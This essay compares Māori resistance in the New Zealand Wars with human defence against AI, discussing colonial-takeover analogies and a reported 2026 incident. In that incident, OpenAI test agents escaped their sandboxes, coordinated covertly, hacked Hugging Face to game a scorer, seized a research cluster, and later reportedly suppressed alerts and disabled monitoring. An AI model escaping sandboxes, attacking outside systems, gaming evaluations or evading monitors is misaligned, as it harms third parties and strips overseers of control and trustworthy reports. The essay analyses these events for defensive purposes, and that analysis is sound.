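Good intelligence helped Māori choose where to fight, but it did not give them more men. They could see the army building a road to the Waikato border in 1862 but could not stop it. Better information helped the British most when they had enough troops to act on it quickly, as at Te Ranga. Intelligence therefore helps explain particular battles, especially the British defeats, better than it explains the result of the wars.

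### Ranking the causes

The Crown won mainly because it had a full-time army that it could reinforce and feed. The regiments and militia that joined Cameron from overseas after July 1863 allowed him to conquer the Waikato and fight at Tauranga within a year. Numbers alone had not been enough in Taranaki in 1860–61, where about 3,000 imperial troops faced no more than 1,000 Māori at a time and got only a truce. Taylor's argument that supply decided the wars explains much of the difference between the Taranaki and Waikato campaigns, but in the Waikato both supply and numbers contributed to the Crown's success.

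Māori were short of labour more than of farming skill. Piper quotes Belich's view that the Māori economy could not spare fighters for more than a few weeks. O'Malley objects to Simons's description of Māori society as "still largely subsistence", because it overlooks how much the Māori economy had grown in the two decades after 1840. The large fields at Rangiaowhia support O'Malley's objection, though a bigger farming economy also gave the British more to capture.

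The imperial army cannot explain the Crown's success after 1866, because most of its troops had left. In Tītokowaru's war and the pursuit of Te Kooti, the colony relied on its own recruits and on kūpapa. Division among Māori is therefore the second most important reason the Crown won. Piper regards Te Ahuahu, which Nene's people won in June 1845 without any British troops, as the government's only clear victory in the Northern War. Te Arawa kept reinforcements from reaching the Māori King's side in 1864, and Keepa's men hunted Tītokowaru through forest where the constabulary struggled. According to Simons's summary, the historian Ron Crosby points out that the Crown had Māori allies in every war and might not have won without them.

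Kūpapa had local reasons for their choices, and there was no single Māori side for them to betray. More broadly, the Crown could usually fight its opponents one district at a time. Ngāpuhi stayed out of the wars of the 1860s, and Tītokowaru began his war after the Waikato tribes had lost theirs. The Kīngitanga was the main exception, and the best evidence against treating division as the main reason the Crown won. It brought many tribes together in 1863, yet its people suffered one of the heaviest defeats and the largest permanent loss of land. Unity helped them build large barrier pā, but they still had to leave those forts to plant and harvest.

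The third reason the Crown won was the growth in settler numbers. There were only about 2,000 settlers in 1840. Census takers counted 56,049 Māori in 1857–58, or about 59,000 after adjustment for people they missed. Simons describes the two populations as more or less equal when the wars of the 1860s began, though National Geographic's *Inside the New Zealand Wars* says that settlers already outnumbered Māori by 1858. By the early 1870s there were more than 250,000 settlers and fewer than 50,000 Māori.

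This growth did not win the Waikato campaign, because regular soldiers did most of the fighting and many of the newcomers were in the South Island. Settler numbers mattered more in the next few years, when the colony had to replace its losses without the British Army. They also made it hard for Māori to recover by waiting. In 1845, with few settlers in the north, the Crown could win a siege there and still not govern the interior.

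Confiscation contributed least to the Crown's victory, because the army had already won the main battles in the Waikato and at Tauranga when the government took the land. But confiscation did the most to make the defeat permanent.

### What the resistance gained

Heke and Kawiti got the best terms. Simons thinks Ruapekapeka was a decisive British victory, because the Fencibles, retired soldiers whom the government settled around Auckland after 1847, faced south towards the Waikato, and he takes this to mean that nobody feared Ngāpuhi any longer. O'Malley replies that the government first planned a Fencible settlement at Kerikeri, in the Bay of Islands, and that Heke in effect vetoed it. A newspaper joked that settlers there would be the "Defencelessibles". If the Crown had imposed its authority in the north, Heke could hardly have stopped the plan. Piper describes Northland as still a stronghold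 of Māori land ownership.

Resistance in Taranaki made Grey give up the Waitara purchase in 1863, though the Crown later confiscated land there. Tītokowaru pushed settlement back for a few months. He did not recover the confiscated land, but the Crown could not occupy all of it for years, which gave Te Whiti and Tohu room to build Parihaka.

The longest-lasting gain was the King Country, the district south of the Pūniu River. After 1864 Ngāti Maniapoto and King Tāwhiao's followers governed themselves there behind the aukati, a boundary that Pākehā could not safely cross without permission. The government's courts and land buyers had no power in the district. Te Kooti took refuge there in 1872, and the government did not send an army after him.

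Māori fighting was only one reason the district stayed independent. Its remoteness protected it, and the colony already had more confiscated land than it could settle. The government also had reason to avoid another war, because imperial regiments were leaving and it had struggled to defeat a few hundred of Tītokowaru's followers in easier country. It guarded its side of the border instead of invading.

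Tāwhiao made peace in 1881. Ngāti Maniapoto leaders then negotiated with the government over a railway through the district, and construction there began in 1885. Ngāti Maniapoto had kept control of their land for about two decades after Ōrākau, but the railway, the Native Land Court and government land buying opened it to settlers without another battle.

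## What Māori defence suggests for human defence against AI

Some AI researchers worry that people could lose control of AI systems. Companies train these systems largely by rewarding results, and a system can end up pursuing a goal nobody intended. This matters little while the system is weak. But a system that could plan better than people, invent better technology and run as thousands of copies might take control of computers, money or weapons to reach its goal, and people might not be able to take them back. Nobody has faced an opponent like that, so some writers have looked at how peoples in the past defended themselves against a stronger power.

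### Arguments from colonial conquest

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three early sixteenth-century conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. All three had far fewer resources than their opponents and quarrelled with rivals on their own side. Their weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo thinks they won because they also had more experience of such campaigns, which helped them plan and recruit local allies. By his figures, Cortés made his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allied warriors.

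He concludes that an AI system could take over much of the world without godlike technology. It might win by being somewhat better than its opponents at strategy and diplomacy, perhaps as the adviser to one group of people fighting another. He also warns that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived, and Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that the Spaniards would still have been heavily outnumbered if nine in ten of their opponents had died. He limited his conclusion to periods of "chaos & disruption" for a time, but dropped the limit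 after reading three long histories. His reply is only partly convincing, because a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people may be unable to raise an army, and Afonso took ports rather than whole countries.

The New Zealand Wars count against the idea that a small force with a modest advantage can usually win quickly. They are a useful test because no epidemic decided the campaigns. In 1845 Despard had heavier guns than Kawiti and several hundred Māori allies, but he could not hold the interior of the Bay of Islands. The Crown conquered the Waikato after building up a force of 12,000 against at most 4,000. Kokotajlo's point about allies holds up better, since the Crown had Māori allies in every war.

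Another critic, in an online discussion of AI risk, argued that colonists wanted land and AI systems do not. The critic said that a model has no goals of its own and does nothing until someone prompts it, and that the danger comes from people using a powerful tool carelessly, as they did when they bred resistant bacteria by misusing antibiotics. AI systems don't need farmland like that at Rangiaowhia, but they could still take other people's property if that helped them finish a task someone had given them, as a group of AI systems did in July 2026.

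In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel asks what the weaker side should do. The Aztecs could have killed Cortés and risked a worse invasion, shown their strength and then bargained, or allied with him early. Their enemies the Tlaxcala did ally with him early, and won tribute exemptions and the right to bear arms. Even with hindsight, Zabel finds it hard to say which option would have been best for the Aztecs. One reader replied that allying quickly looked like a robust strategy because the Spanish mainly wanted trade and recognition. The answer was that the Spanish also wanted gold and forced labour, and that the Aztecs could not easily have known what the Spanish wanted.

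Zabel thinks Māori kept more than Aboriginal Australians did partly because they had adopted firearms, built strong forts and had leaders the British could negotiate with. She also credits the humanitarian movement in Britain, which had grown by the time the British settled New Zealand. She advises a weaker party to adopt the stronger side's technology fast, stay united, learn how the other side works, and make its power to inflict losses known without provoking reprisals.

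The New Zealand record supports parts of this argument. Heke and Kawiti inflicted losses on the British, bargained, and kept their land. The case for allying early is weaker. Kūpapa leaders gained arms, pay and standing. But the Crown also confiscated land from people who had not fought it, and it confiscated none from Ngāti Maniapoto, who fought it in two wars.

A writer in another online discussion cited the Musket Wars as a case where people could act on early knowledge of European technology. The first tribes to get guns gained territory, but the writer thought the result was terrible for Māori as a whole and compared it to a race to build AI. The comparison has some force, because the Musket Wars killed perhaps ten times as many Māori as died fighting the Crown, though they also led Māori to build forts that left the survivors better prepared for the British.

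Māori scholars who call AI a coloniser usually mean something other than AI escaping human control. In *AI*, an essay on the Stanford Humanities Center's website, Hēmi Whaanga takes up Professor Rangi Matamua's question of whether AI is the new coloniser of Indigenous peoples. He fears that AI could speed up the loss of Indigenous languages, and he asks who will control and store the knowledge that Māori families have passed down. He also notes that international statements of AI principles rarely discuss Indigenous rights. In his account, the danger comes from people and companies using AI.

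### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on a computer without a person directing each step. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

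Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of the three work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

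OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to find out how the test scored them. Many already had a correct answer but wrongly reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had got it, so they attacked another company. The attack did not improve their scores.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI's own staff had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show:

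| 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its importance |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service that supplied their software | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
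| 8 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | After another alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and on 20 July linked them to Hugging Face |

Twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the discovery that they had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the failure to signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning as it works and flags dangerous plans, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim may be too favourable, because the company improved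 the software using what it learnt from the incident.

Hugging Face did better, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI software with spotting the intrusion and sorting through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial AI models that the company tried first refused to help, because their safety rules could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Its staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

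Afterwards OpenAI told its responders to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A later episode suggests that this rule was hard to follow. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises a complaint that California filed on 16 November. It alleges that another agent escaped during training on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested these claims, and the losses of control were not necessarily successful attacks.

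OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* offers some support, reporting that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results.

### Did people in 2026 have the same advantages?

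Māori forts worked because of conditions that an AI opponent might not allow. Māori had about 25 years to buy and study muskets before their first war with Britain. People can also buy AI systems, study them and use them in defence, as Hugging Face did. But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one that outsiders could not buy, much as Māori had muskets but no Armstrong guns. AI agents also may not do what their owners intend, which was not a problem with muskets. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that in early October OpenAI reported agents inside the company suppressing alerts and switching off monitoring. People who use AI to monitor other AI therefore also need to check the AI doing the monitoring.

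Māori could also survive early defeats. Kawiti lost dozens of men at Puketutu in May 1845 and was building Ōhaeawai within weeks. Hugging Face survived its defeat well and found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. But the agents were after a test score, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker that meant to do lasting damage might leave less to rebuild. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), by one of the independent investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

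Pā builders usually chose their ground, but then they needed the enemy to attack it. OpenAI also chose its ground, since it designed the sandboxes, but the agents got out through a service it had left open to deliver software. The outcome looked more like Meremere, where steamers carried troops past the defences, than Ōhaeawai. Hugging Face could not choose its ground. When networks connect nearly everything, an attacker can look for the weakest place, and defenders cannot easily tempt it to attack the strongest.

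The Māori ability to build defences with few resources is easier to match, since some of the best protections against AI agents also take few resources. OpenAI found that agents were more than a hundred times less likely to break into other systems when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ordinary customers.

Several barriers also work much better than one. Suppose each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered had been a separate attempt to break in, and that a single barrier stopped all but one attempt in 10,000. The chance of at least one success would be about 83 per cent. A second barrier, equally effective and independent of the first, would cut the chance to about 0.02 per cent. OpenAI recommends overlapping, independent controls for this reason, and the builders of Ōhaeawai followed the same principle. However, the calculation overstates the protection,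 because agents learn from failed attempts and can sometimes get past several barriers the same way.

Investigating an attack costs more than preventing one. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their partial study used about $400,000 of AI computing.

### How fast the opponent changes

Māori had 179 days between the assault on Ōhaeawai and the opening bombardment of Ruapekapeka. They had 53 days between Gate Pā and Te Ranga, which was too few. To compare these intervals with AI, the most useful published measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196 days or so since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later estimated 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for tasks that models complete 80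 per cent of the time (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). If an opponent improved at these rates, its time horizon would grow this much between battles:

| Doubling time | Ōhaeawai to Ruapekapeka (179 days) | Gate Pā to Te Ranga (53 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 4 times longer | 1.5 times longer |
| 128 days (UK AI Security Institute) | 2.6 times longer | 1.3 times longer |
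| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.9 times longer | 1.2 times longer |

METR has warned against reading too much into its figures. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and in May it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models have reached that limit, so nobody can say with confidence how fast the measure is growing now. A model that can work alone for twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous, because task length does not measure military strength.

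The comparison is still useful because Māori faced an opponent that grew about this fast. Cameron's force quadrupled between July and late December 1863, doubling in less than three months. The defenders of the Waikato could not keep up, even with designs that had worked in Taranaki. Cameron's army stopped growing once the government had no more regiments and settlers to send him, but it is not clear when AI systems will reach a similar limit.

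The agents at OpenAI also adapted much faster than either side in New Zealand. A day after the company resumed testing, the agents had built a new message board, and they shared lessons almost immediately. More than 50 agents were using the main board within hours of its first message. Māori lessons mostly travelled with the people who had learnt them, who could die in battle. Shutting down an agent does not destroy what it has already shared or the model it runs on.

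### What corresponds to numbers, supply and land

Good forts mainly gave Māori more time, while numbers, supply and land decided the result. People defending themselves against AI would therefore need to know what the equivalents of numbers, supply and land are in that conflict.

The AI equivalent of troop numbers is mostly computing power. Cameron had to wait for regiments to sail from India, but an AI developer can start more copies of a model as soon as it has computers to run them on. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests. A skilled person takes about twenty years to raise and train. In 1864, Māori would have held the odds steady by causing three casualties for each one they suffered. That ratio would not be enough against copies of a program, because the opponent could replace its losses almost at once for as long as it had the computers.

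Supply corresponds to the chips and electricity that keep those computers running, and the money that pays for them. An AI system that controlled its own supply could keep fighting after many defeats, as the British Army did.

The loss of land is harder to match with a modern equivalent. Māori fed their fighters from their land, but most people today live on wages and public services, so the closest equivalent is an economy that cannot run without AI. A country in that position might find it too expensive to switch off an AI system it no longer trusted. Hapū depended on traders in a similar way in the 1820s, when they could not safely do without muskets.

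California shows how such dependence could begin. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, but a state that relied on AI companies for most of its income would find that harder to do.

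The loss of control might not involve a battle, just as the opening of the King Country did not. Kokotajlo's AI advisers could gain power if officials and companies handed them one decision after another, each for a sensible reason. Like the kūpapa, these officials and companies would be acting on their own local interests, not out of loyalty to the side they were helping.

### The reverse reading

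For now, people are in the Crown's position, because they own the data centres, pay for the electricity and decide which models to run. The agents of July 2026 were more like a garrison that fought well from hidden positions but depended on someone else for food. When OpenAI finally acted, it cut off much of their network access, then stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July, without having to outwit the agents. Cameron emptied Pāterangi in the same way, by taking the garrison's food.

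The comparison is about who held the supplies, not who was in the right. Māori were defending their homes against an invasion, and an AI agent cheating on a test has no comparable justification.

On this reading, the lessons for human defence come from British mistakes. When OpenAI's staff left the test running on 27 June, they gave the agents time, much as Grey's orders gave Puhirake time to build. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same purpose as Cameron's later order to attack at once. British officers could also forget what earlier campaigns had taught them without serious consequences, because reinforcements soon made up for a defeat.

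People's control of computers is a less secure advantage than the Crown's control of supplies was. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, rather as if Kawiti's men had captured the harbour where the British landed their supplies. OpenAI could still turn the computers off, and it regained control within days. But controlling computers is only an advantage while people can tell who is using them.

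People also have an advantage that neither side had in New Zealand, because they train the systems they may later have to resist. Māori could not choose what the British Army wanted. OpenAI partly wasted this advantage, since its training rewarded some of the cheating that later spread through the tests. It is now building training tasks that reward models for stopping when a task is impossible.

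### Better defences

Some proposals would use technology to strengthen the defenders. Hugging Face advises companies to check a capable AI model of their own and have it ready before an attack. OpenAI recommends that organisations continually use AI agents to attack their own systems, to find the gaps before attackers do. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told a conference in November that open models should be part of the response to AI risks. He also put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at close to zero.

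Delangue's company hosts open models, so he has an interest in this argument. Exame points out that his estimate is a personal judgement, not a measurement, and that anyone running an open model still needs security controls. The harder objection is that attackers can download the same models. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and warns that people may deliberately use them for attacks.

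The Musket Wars support the same conclusion. Muskets helped every tribe that got them, but the fighting was worst while only some tribes had them. That suggests helping the weakest defenders first, such as hospitals and small companies, because the largest AI companies can already pay for protection. Defensive technology is worth having, but like the pā, it mainly gives defenders more time.

### Social resilience

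Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, have proposed "AI resilience", a set of organisations and systems that would help society withstand AI disruptions and recover from them. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, they compare it with the road improvements and seat belt laws that made cars safer without stopping people from driving. They think the future will be safer if many people have access to powerful AI.

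Māori resistance lasted as long as it did because people could abandon a fort and go on living off fields elsewhere. Keeping ways to run a hospital or a payment system without AI would serve the same purpose. But this kind of resilience failed when the Crown took the fields, and it would fail if an AI system could reach the backup as easily as the main system.

The comparison with cars is also weaker than it looks, because cars do not search for gaps in a guard rail or tell other cars where they are. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, makes a different objection in his lawsuit, calling the attack on Hugging Face the "predictable result" of a company culture that put growth before safety (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). On his account, the company that builds the system has the first duty, and teaching the public to cope with escapes is no substitute for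 preventing them.

### A slower pace

The remaining proposal is to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide agreement on pace, and cooperation between governments. OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the July attack and put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards.

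The fighting at Tauranga shows how much time to prepare can help defenders. Puhirake won when he had 13 days to prepare and lost when he had only a few hours. But time does not always help the weaker side more. Both sides used the truce of 1861–63 to prepare for war in the Waikato, and the Crown had far more to spend. A pause in AI training would have the same weakness if companies kept buying chips, because they could start much larger training runs as soon as it ended.

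Some critics think a general slowdown is unnecessary. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied this in September and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Delangue's estimate would also make a slowdown hard to justify. It is easier for one company to delay a model than for several to agree on a slowdown, but a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, which is a reason to end the pause early.

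How a company uses a pause matters as much as how long it lasts. OpenAI used its pause to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. If the account of 20 September in California's complaint is accurate, the company had become much faster at noticing an escape than at stopping one.
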